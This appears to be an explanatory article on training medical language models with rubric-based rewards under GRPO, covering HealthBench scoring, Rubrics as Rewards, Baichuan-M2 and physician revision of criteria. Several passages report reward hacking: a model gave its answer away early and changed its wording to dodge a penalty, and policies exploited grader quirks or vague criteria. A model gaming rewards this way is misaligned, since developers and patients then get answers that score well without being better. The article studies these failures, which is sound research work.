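# Physician-written rubrics as rewards for training medical language models

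## Three ways to reward a clinical answer

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write ideal answers, but it does require a scoring procedure, which is difficult to supply for medical advice. A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish baby gets several paragraphs back, and a computer program can't look up whether they are good.

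One approach is to train only on questions with a single checkable answer, such as exam questions. Another is to have a second language model rate the whole answer. The third is to use a rubric, a list of criteria for one question, each worth some number of points. A language model called the grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the points for the criteria it meets add up to the reward. The best-known rubrics in medicine are those physicians wrote for HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025.

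### From reward to changed model

Whichever procedure supplies the reward, the next step can be the same. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used on mathematics problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network about as large as the model itself to predict how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of answers from the policy, the usual name for the model in training, and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. With $r_i$ for the reward of the $i$-th of $G$ answers, the advantage of that answer is

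$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer $i$ gets the same advantage. The algorithm then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. A clip and a penalty limit each update. The clip caps how much a change in a token's probability can count, and the penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 16 when applying GRPO to medical prompts.

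If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) gives questions that are far too easy or far too hard as the typical case, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem when the sampled answers are too similar. A useful reward therefore has to distinguish between answers to the same question. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a tiny gap between two rewards becomes a large advantage if the other rewards in the group are just as close together.

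### A stored letter

The following case, including its answers and scores, is invented. A parent writes that a six-week-old has a temperature of 38.4 °C and asks what to do.

Britain's NHS, on its page *fever in children*, tells parents to call 111, its urgent-advice line, if a child under three months has a temperature of 38 °C or higher. *Guideline adherence in febrile children below 3 months visiting European Emergency Departments* puts the risk of a serious bacterial infection, such as sepsis or meningitis, at 5 to 15 per cent among infants of this age with a fever, and it is hard to tell these infections from the viral illnesses that most of the infants have.

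An examiner could turn the case into a question with four options: (A) take the infant for emergency assessment today, (B) give paracetamol and check again tomorrow, (C) sponge the infant with cool water, (D) wait at home to see whether the fever passes. The stored answer is A, so an exact-match reward is 1 if the policy's final letter is A and 0 otherwise. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical board questions in nearly this way, but they used PPO instead of GRPO and gave a reward of −1 for output in the wrong format. Their whole reward function takes seven lines of pseudocode.

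The reward takes little compute and defines correctness unambiguously, but a policy can easily earn it by luck. Guessing blindly among four options earns 0.25 on average. Suppose a policy guesses eight times and picks the correct answer, A, twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each lucky answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each unlucky one gets −0.58. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky answers, sound or not. Much of this noise cancels over thousands of questions, but no single reward can be used to tell whether the reasoning was sound.

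Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem in their training run, although their questions had more than four options. Midway through, the model began to state its answer at the start of its reasoning and to shorten the rest. When they tried to penalise this, the model switched to other wordings that gave the answer away early. They suggest that the options in the prompt narrow the possible answers so much that the model can earn the reward with a shortcut. They also concede that multiple choice does not represent conversation or report writing. This is a larger limitation, because parents don't send a list of possible answers with their questions.

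### One number from a judge

The simplest reward for an open answer is a rating. As a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues prompted a judge model to rate the overall quality of a response from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent", and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. In a second version, they also gave the judge model a reference answer for comparison.

This works for any prompt, and nobody has to write criteria. But suppose the reply to the parent is only "Take the baby to an emergency department now." A judge model might rate it 6 because it is curt or 9 because it is right. Both ratings are defensible, and the number alone doesn't show which consideration decided it. A developer who wants urgency to count for more than politeness can only adjust the wording of the judge's prompt. The scale is also coarse, so with ten possible ratings and sixteen answers in a group, some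 answers must tie.

### A rubric, and the HealthBench score

Here is an invented rubric for the same message.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says the infant needs emergency assessment today | 8 |
| Says so in the opening lines | 4 |
| Asks about feeding and alertness | 4 |
| Explains how to measure temperature | 3 |
| Advises on fluids | 3 |
| Says when to seek help again | 3 |
| Advises waiting at home | −8 |

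The last criterion describes something the answer should not do, so meeting it costs points. HealthBench turns such a list into a score by dividing the points of all met criteria by the sum of the positive points:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j p_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the point value of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The positive points in the table add up to 25. An answer that meets all six positive criteria scores 1. If it also advises waiting, its score drops to 17/25 = 0.68. An answer that only advises waiting scores −8/25 = −0.32.

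Accounts of HealthBench differ on how it handles such negative scores. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over all conversations and then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) also lets a single conversation score below zero. The pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead clips each conversation's score separately. This difference matters when the score is used as a reward. If each answer's score is clipped, the reply that tells the parent to wait at home and a reply that is merely useless both earn 0, so GRPO treats them the same.

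Gunjal and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They phrase every pitfall as something the answer avoids, and divide by the sum of all weights. In the fever rubric, the last line would become "does not advise waiting at home", worth +8, and the denominator would grow to 33. An empty reply would meet that criterion and score 8/33 = 0.24, whereas it scores 0 under the HealthBench formula.

Their paper also shows that exact match is a rubric with a single criterion. Suppose a rubric has one criterion, "the final answer equals the stored answer", with weight 1. The numerator then has one term, the denominator is 1, and the score is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The algebra is right, but it leaves out a practical difference. A few lines of code can check whether two letters are equal, while checking whether an answer "explains how to measure temperature" requires a reader. In training,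 that reader is another language model, which can be wrong.

Under explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and the formula adds up the results. Under implicit aggregation, the grader gets the whole rubric at once and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. This second method is a cross between a rubric and a judge's rating, because the criteria are written down but the grader decides how much each one counts.

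### What HealthBench contains

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that the tested model must answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe the conversations as largely model-generated. They count 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and name GPT-4.1 as the grader. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

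Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Context awareness covers whether the answer suits the user's role and circumstances and whether the model asks for missing details, so the question about feeding and alertness would belong there. The conversations are grouped by situation into seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

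Most criteria are case-specific, meaning a physician wrote each one for a single conversation. Another 34 are consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on and which apply to many conversations. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one consensus criterion with positive points. Physicians can agree on the wording of a criterion but still disagree on whether an answer meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the verdicts.

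In one example from the harder part of HealthBench, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. Under the criteria that Ravichandran and colleagues print, an answer earns 10 points for telling the user in the first one or two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids to support the circulation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Their own company's assistant mentioned the fluids, gave no dose and never told the user to call anyone. Its score is therefore −3 out of 25, or −0.12 before any clipping.

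### Why "middle ground"

Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a middle ground between "binary correctness signals and coarse preference rankings". Preference rankings are judgments of which of two answers is better, and developers commonly train a reward model on large numbers of them. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models tend to reward length and formatting. A judge model's overall rating needs no such training data, but like a reward model's score, it reduces an answer to one opaque number.

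Grading with a rubric is less certain than exact match and takes more computation. With 16 answers per prompt and HealthBench's median of 11 criteria, explicit aggregation requires 176 grader verdicts per prompt, while exact match requires 16 letter comparisons. But a rubric lets the policy train on the question the parent actually asked, and it gives credit for partial success. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward should also be rarer, since answers can differ on any of the criteria.

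A judge model giving an overall rating can consider anything in the answer, whereas a grader under explicit aggregation considers only the criteria in the rubric. The NHS page says not to give ibuprofen to a child under three months. The invented rubric has no criterion about ibuprofen, so a reply that meets all six positive criteria and then recommends a dose of it still scores a perfect 1. Hisada and colleagues cite earlier work that also found rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. A rubric does give the developer a record of why an answer scored as it did, and point values to change if the priorities look wrong.

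*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark with rubrics derived from clinical guidelines, criticizes those point values because people write and weight each HealthBench item with no transparent rationale for why one matters more than another. The proposers of a rival have an interest in saying so, but the fever rubric supports the criticism, since it doesn't explain why emergency assessment should be worth 8 points rather than 7 or 10.

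### Two answers to the parent

Suppose the policy produces two kinds of reply. The short one reads: "A fever of 38.4 °C at six weeks needs emergency assessment today. Please go now." It meets only the first two criteria, so it scores 12/25 = 0.48.

The long reply is warm and thorough. It asks how the baby is feeding and whether she is alert, explains how to take a reliable temperature, gives advice on fluids and lists the signs that should make the parent seek help again. It does not tell the parent to wait at home, but it never says that the infant needs to be seen today. It misses the first two criteria and meets the other four, earning 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 of 25 points, or 0.52.

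The long reply scores higher, but that result depends on the weight given to emergency assessment. At 9 points the two replies tie, and at 10 the short one leads by 14/27 to 13/27. Zheng and colleagues call HealthBench's scoring compensatory, because points from one criterion can make up for the loss of another and no minimum applies. They warn that average scores can reward answers that meet isolated criteria but omit key safety checks. They propose a benchmark score that gives no credit below a minimum number of met criteria. That would not help this parent, because the long reply meets four criteria and the short one meets two.

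A rubric can deduct points for the omission, as the haemophilia rubric does, and the long reply would then lose. Not every rubric does this. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running out of oxygen. The assistant's answer fails the criterion for an early and clear emergency referral but still scores 0.5.

A gap of 0.04 would hardly show on a leaderboard, but it can determine the update in GRPO. If a group of eight contains four short replies that score 0.48 and four long ones that score 0.52, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so every long reply gets an advantage of +1 and every short one gets −1. The update makes the policy less likely to send the infant to hospital.

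## Training a model against rubrics, step by step

The fever example shows how one rubric can steer a single update the wrong way. Learning what rubric rewards do over thousands of prompts takes a full training run. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI reported one such run in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Several later papers build on that run.

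### Writing the criteria

The run began with 20,166 medical prompts, half of them about diagnosis, from existing collections of reasoning questions. GPT-4o, rather than physicians, wrote the criteria. For each question, it received a reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check. It wrote 7.5 on average and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

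One question describes a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. The rubric has two Essential criteria (apply the formula and recommend about 150 mEq) and three Important ones (explain why the correction is partial, show the steps, and use the patient's values). It also has one Optional criterion about interpreting a blood result and one Pitfall about the risk of overcorrection.

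### From criteria to reward

Under explicit aggregation, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the grader's 1 or 0 for criterion $j$. The weight $w_j$ depends only on the label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's values and then recommends the full 780 mEq. It earns 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7, for a reward of 0.32.

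That calculation assumes the answer fails the Pitfall criterion, as it would with pitfalls phrased as things the answer avoids. But the Pitfall in Gunjal and colleagues' printed example begins "Does not mention the risks", the form they told GPT-4o to use. A grader reading it literally would count the dangerous answer as meeting the criterion, raising the reward to 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. The paper doesn't explain how the wording changed from one form to the other.

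For implicit aggregation, the grader $f$ sees the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and all the criteria $d_1,\dots,d_k$ with their labels, and returns one rating:

$$r = f(x, y, \{d_1,\dots,d_k\})$$

With 16 answers per prompt, this takes 16 calls to the grader instead of about 120.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded its answers. Training took 300 GRPO updates on one machine with eight GPUs.

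### Comparing rubrics with ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy on the two rubric-free rewards described earlier, a plain rating and a rating against a reference answer, and then tested all the policies on HealthBench. Implicit aggregation did best, beating the plain rating by up to 31 per cent in relative terms but the rating against a reference by only a small margin. Explicit aggregation did worse than implicit, and the researchers call its fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret.

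They also tried one fixed rubric for every prompt, with four equally weighted criteria: the answer is correct, complete, concise and helpful. The policy trained on this rubric did worse than those trained on case-specific criteria. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. Coarse scoring may also have contributed, because four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers must tie. Reusable criteria can be more fine-grained. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results with 29 of them, from which a model selects those that suit each prompt.

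None of these runs used physician-written criteria. For a comparison that did, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
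| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Fine-tuning, which here means training the policy to imitate one expert answer per prompt, ranked last. Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain rating raises the score by about 8 points, and using the reference answer to write the rubric raises it by 12. A reference answer alone therefore provides much of the apparent benefit of rubrics.

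The paper claims that even its weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but the gap in the table is 0.3 points, and the table has no error bars. Another table in the paper suggests that such a gap means little. It reports 37.2 per cent for what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9 per cent run, with the same training set and with o3-mini writing the rubrics from reference answers. The two runs may differ in some unstated way, such as the aggregation, but the unexplained 1.3-point difference is larger than both the 0.3-point gap and the 1.1-point gap between physician-written rubrics and the best model-written ones. The paper calls those two kinds of rubric comparable, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

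The 37.2 per cent run was the baseline for tests that removed parts of the rubric. With only the Essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9. Without the Pitfalls it stayed at 37.2, and without the category labels it rose to 38.8. The broader rubrics seem to have helped somewhat, but there is no sign that the weights did. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the Pitfalls had no effect because models are bad at anticipating the mistakes a pitfall should catch. If the Pitfalls kept the "does not mention" wording, that would be another reason.

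The quality of the model writing the rubrics made a modest difference. When six models each wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policies trained on them scored between 31.1 and 34.2 per cent, with GPT-4o's rubrics producing the highest score.

### Small graders

Rubrics also made weaker graders more useful. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. They checked how often a grader scored the original higher. Graders of every size did this more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. The task is somewhat artificial because o3 was told to add the faults.

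The pattern is less regular when the grader supplies the reward for training. Rubrics helped most with the smallest grader, but the gains didn't shrink steadily as graders got larger. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen grader, replacing plain ratings with rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent. The gain was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter grader, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

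### Training on one class of criteria at a time

All the explicit rewards so far add every criterion into one sum. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that a response can then make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. Their method rewards only one of the five HealthBench axes, such as accuracy or completeness, during each pass through the training data.

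Suppose the fever rubric's only accuracy criterion is whether the reply recommends emergency assessment. In an accuracy pass, the short reply earns 1 and the long, reassuring one earns 0, no matter how much advice about fluids it includes. A completeness pass might score the long reply higher.

Lan and colleagues trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, tested on the other 1,000, and averaged the results over five random seeds. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded both the training and test answers.

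| Policy | All criteria together | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but appear at every size. Training was also faster. A step with the 4B policy took 120 seconds instead of 260 because the grader had fewer criteria to read.

The paper explains the gains by the spread of the rewards. Let the combined reward be a weighted average of the class rewards, with class shares $\beta_m$ that add up to 1. If each class reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two stays below $\rho$, then

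$$\mathrm{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\right) < \sigma^2$$

Averaging partly cancels the differences between classes, so the combined reward varies less from answer to answer. Within a group of 16 answers, the variance was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. Lan and colleagues argue that lower variance weakens the learning signal.

The inequality holds under its assumptions, but the argument based on it is incomplete. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. A narrower spread matters only if it has another effect, such as bringing real differences between responses closer to the size of the grader's errors. Another possible explanation is that alternation gives each class equal training time, including classes that contribute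 few points to the sum.

The order of the classes also affects the result. Starting with the 4B policy, the researchers tried each class on a fraction of the data before every pass and kept the one that gave the best checkpoint. With 30 per cent of the data, this raised the score from 0.712 to 0.746. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for making these choices. If the researchers compared checkpoints on the test conversations, part of the gain comes from picking checkpoints that happened to score well on those conversations.

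### Heart questions on one graphics card

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, tested how well the method works on modest hardware. They selected the heart-related questions from the 20,166-prompt set and used half to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on reference answers. They used the other half as prompts for GRPO, in which the model wrote six answers per prompt and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded them. Each reinforcement learning run took about 26 hours on one workstation GPU, most of it spent on grading.

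In their training records, only 21 of 6,000 sampled answers met every positive criterion and no negative one. Without partial credit, the rest would have received a reward of zero, and nearly every group would have provided no signal for updating the policy.

The best-scoring reward was

$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the share of positive points earned minus half the share of negative points incurred, with a floor of zero, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The bracket is meant to focus training on prompts with long rubrics, but it can't do that under GRPO as the paper describes it. All six answers to a prompt share the same $n$, so the bracket multiplies every reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

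On 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts, this reward raised accuracy from 0.362 to 0.502. A second reward without the bracket reached 0.498, which fits the algebra. The baseline of 0.362 already includes the fine-tuning on reference answers, so the gain comes from the reinforcement learning stage. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, also rose from 0.532 to 0.668, but this isn't separate evidence because every F1 value in the results table equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy. The paper defines accuracy as agreement with yes-or-no labels from physicians and doesn't explain how it combines several graded criteria into one verdict per answer.

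Ahmadi and colleagues also trained policies with the two original rewards from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Explicit aggregation scored only 0.396 and implicit aggregation 0.412. They attribute these scores to the original rewards' rigid weights, coarse ratings and failure to account for rubric length. Answer length could also explain the difference. Policies trained with the new rewards took almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the original rewards and 5 for the baseline, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that shorter answers are less likely to cover every criterion.

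A clinician coauthor reviewed 56 answers from the best policy. She found 34 acceptable and only one unsafe. On a separate scale, however, she judged that 8 of the 56 could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical advice. Five missed an emergency referral. She gave the lowest of her seven ratings to context awareness, at 2.64 out of 5.

### A patient simulator and a rubric generator

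The experiments described so far used fixed prompts with fixed rubrics. The Chinese company Baichuan built a system that produces both during training. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this system was used to train a model with 32 billion parameters.

A simulator plays the patient. Its scripts combine de-identified medical records with a personality and a social background, so a patient who is short of money may resist an expensive treatment, for example. One component writes the patient's lines, another checks them against the record, and a third decides when the conversation ends.

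A second model, the rubric generator, writes criteria for each conversation. To produce its training data, medical experts first defined what to assess, and language models proposed criteria. Clinicians then selected the criteria that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10. Language models then expanded this seed set.

Dou and colleagues report that the generator's criteria agreed with the clinicians' choices 92.7 per cent of the time over 100 cases. GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same dimension, so "send the infant to hospital today" and "book an appointment this week" could agree, since both concern referral. The figure therefore shows that the generator covers the right topics, but not that its criteria reward the right advice.

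Reinforcement learning had three stages. In the first, the policy answered questions that each had one checkable answer. In the second, it answered open medical questions, and a language model graded the answers with generated rubrics. In the third, it talked with simulated patients. The system repeatedly took an excerpt from the conversation, generated criteria for that point and graded the policy's next reply.

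The developers made two changes to address earlier problems. They removed the standard deviation from the GRPO formula, so in the fever group the advantages would be +0.02 and −0.02 instead of +1 and −1. They also wrote a separate grading prompt for negative criteria because, with a single prompt, the grader often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether the fault was present.

They also found that rubric training made the policy "cover everything", so they added a bonus that favors shorter answers. An answer of $L$ tokens gets $4/\sqrt{L}$, which is 0.2 at 400 tokens and 0.1 at 1,600. The bonus applies only when the group's rubric scores are already high enough, and only to the better answers in the group.

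The finished model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The developers reported that only GPT-5 scored higher at the time, with 46.2. The score can't be credited to rubrics alone, because the model also had extra medical pretraining and fine-tuning on two million examples.

This is an unusually direct account of how clinicians' judgments entered a released model's training, though the paper doesn't report how many clinicians took part or how many criteria they selected. The work from Scale AI and Amazon, by contrast, reports experiments on open models and doesn't disclose how either company trains its own products.

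### Training and testing on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both split HealthBench into training and test conversations, so the policy couldn't score well on the test by memorising answers. The two parts are alike in almost every other respect. They come from the same project, and physicians wrote their criteria under the same procedure. The consensus criteria also appear in both parts, since nearly three quarters of the conversations have at least one.

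This is an in-distribution result. It shows that training taught the policy to meet this kind of criterion in new conversations, but not that the answers improved in ways the criteria don't measure. If HealthBench criteria tend to reward long lists of precautions, a policy that learns to write such lists will score higher on the held-out part too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is named after this danger.

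Training on rubrics that resemble HealthBench's causes a milder version of the problem. Baichuan's criteria use the same range of points as HealthBench's and assess many of the same qualities, and its developers checked the length bonus on a sample of HealthBench conversations. The 20,166-prompt run and the heart study come closer to testing transfer, because their training questions came from other sources and models wrote their criteria.

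Yang and colleagues, at the health-technology company Optum AI, show how to test a model on material less like its training data. They condensed the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench conversations about health data into 29 reusable ones, then trained a model using these as the reward. They graded its test answers with physicians' case-specific criteria, so that the reward didn't also serve as the test. The test prompts came from held-out conversations about health data, HealthBench Hard, and CSEDB, a Chinese dataset in translation. CSEDB is the strongest of these tests because its source, tasks and criteria all differ from HealthBench's, with more emphasis on safety and effectiveness.

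The grader should also change between training and testing. Gunjal and colleagues, Lan and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues all used the same grader for training and for their main test, so a policy that had learned the grader's quirks would still benefit from them in the test. Lan and colleagues measured this effect in a side experiment, where a policy trained on all criteria with a four-billion-parameter grader scored 0.85 with that grader but only 0.63 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The 0.788 in their study also can't be meaningfully compared with the 35.9 per cent in *Rubrics as Rewards*, although both are HealthBench scores, because the two studies used different graders.

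Developers also need a validation set, separate from the test set, for choices such as the order of classes or the size of a length bonus.

Finally, clinicians should compare answers to the same prompts from before and after rubric training, without knowing which is which. Neither human evaluation described here included such a comparison. The heart study's reviewer rated only the trained policy. Baichuan's medical experts compared the company's model with GPT-OSS-120B on 57 complex hospital cases, and preferred the Baichuan model for communication in 67 per cent of evaluations and for safety in 34 per cent. Dou and colleagues attribute part of the overall advantage to closer adherence to Chinese clinical guidelines.

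## Who writes the criteria: physicians, models or both

Gunjal and colleagues got about the same HealthBench score from training with physician-written criteria (34.8 per cent) as with the best model-written ones (35.9 per cent). A few runs are not enough to show that developers have no reason to pay physicians. Developers can also combine the two sources, either by having physicians correct a model's drafts or by turning physicians' judgments on some cases into criteria for many others.

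### Physicians write every rubric

Having physicians write all the criteria takes a lot of work. HealthBench's 262 physicians contributed over 11 months, according to Yang and colleagues. But the resulting criteria contain the medical answer. The haemophilia rubric, for example, awards points for a specific dose of clotting factor, so the grader doesn't have to infer that the patient needs clotting factor.

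Physicians' criteria also contain mistakes. Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians go through 79 HealthBench conversations to adapt them for Japan, and more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control came from the original criteria. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. Her rubric includes these three criteria, shortened here:

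| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific change, such as skipping a dose, without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first | −10 |
| Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue builds up | 7 |
| Says that schedule changes always require seeing a healthcare provider first | −8 |

On these criteria alone, an answer that tells the patient to skip a dose when she is tired and never mentions her psychiatrist scores −3, while one that tells her to see her provider before changing anything scores −8. With everything else equal, GRPO would reinforce the more dangerous advice. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradiction to merging several physicians' criteria without reconciling them.

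Other faults are simpler. One criterion subtracts 8 points from an answer that explains how to follow an emergency dispatcher's instructions, when it should add points. Another reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." The 79 conversations aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of HealthBench's criteria is faulty.

### Physicians revise a model's draft

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model draft criteria for physicians to correct, which is usually quicker than having physicians write them. They used 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two competing answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. They all agreed on 55.2 per cent of the pairs, and the majority decided the rest. GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.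 One physician marked errors, ambiguities and omissions in the draft, and a second checked the revised version. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round, and none needed more than three.

The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per rubric. That is very cheap, but it amounts to only 5.4 minutes of physician time per rubric, shared between at least two people who had to read a question, two answers and a list of criteria. The paper reports how many rounds of revision each rubric took but not how many criteria the physicians changed.

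Lyu and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same questions with different versions of the criteria. They tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, which draws on health records and expert-written scenarios. The "principles" in the last two rows are reusable criteria, explained in the next part of this section.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all | LLMEval-Med reasoning | LLMEval-Med safety and ethics | LLMEval-Med understanding |
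|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 49.8 |
| Model drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.9 |
| Principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 52.6 |
| Principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 55.4 |

The unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points that the model gained on HealthBench Hard, and revision added the other 1.7. Revision added more on the full HealthBench (4.1 points) and on the reasoning questions (6.9), but on safety and ethics the unrevised drafts did better by 3.6 points. The paper also credits the physicians' edits with more consistent triage and less gaming of vague criteria, neither of which the table measures directly. The table gives no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the physicians' revisions helped on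 four of the five measures, at a cost of about two dollars per question.

### What the Japanese physicians changed

Hisada and colleagues recorded every edit, so their project is the best available account of what revision involves. GPT-5.5 first translated the 79 conversations and their criteria into Japanese without adapting them. It then used web search to draft a version that fitted Japanese emergency numbers, medicines, guidelines and insurance, and cited a source for its changes. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft, and decided what to do with each criterion.

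The specialists adopted the model's draft for 80.7 per cent of the criteria and the plain translation for 14.5 per cent. They rewrote 4.4 per cent from scratch and deleted the rest. Two other physicians then reviewed each criterion without knowing whether it came from the translation, the model or the specialist. Both approved 93.6 per cent without changes. The researchers allotted an hour of physician time per conversation, about eleven times what Lyu and colleagues spent per rubric. They paid the physicians about 860,000 yen in total.

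GPT-5.5 only had to adapt criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench, so the 4.4 per cent figure isn't an error rate for a model writing medical rubrics from scratch. The specialists also saw its suggestions before deciding, which may have made them more likely to accept its wording. The second figure needs similar care, because the reviewers were checking text that a specialist had already approved. They marked almost everything as having no issue, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was near zero.

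The reviewers asked for changes to 14.1 per cent of the criteria for which the specialist had kept the plain translation, but to only 5.0 per cent of those for which the specialist had adopted the model's adapted draft. Leaving a foreign criterion alone was evidently riskier than accepting the model's adaptation. In the five localization errors that reached the reviewers, the criterion looked adapted because it included a Japanese term, but its substance was still foreign. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

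Hisada and colleagues also found that the model tended to add detail, while physicians changed point values, split compound criteria and removed duplicates. They take this as evidence that structural changes need specialist judgment. But they had instructed GPT-5.5 not to change the points or add, delete, merge or split criteria. Those instructions partly determined the difference, and a model with more freedom might have made some of the physicians' changes itself.

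### Why translation isn't enough

The Japanese project also measured how much revising the criteria changed the verdicts. In 44 of the conversations, the user's messages were the same in the translated and adapted versions, so the researchers could grade identical answers with both sets of criteria. Grading an answer twice with an unchanged criterion produced different verdicts 7.3 per cent of the time. The verdicts differed 17.7 per cent of the time for criteria whose text had changed, and 25.5 per cent of the time for those adapted specifically to Japan.

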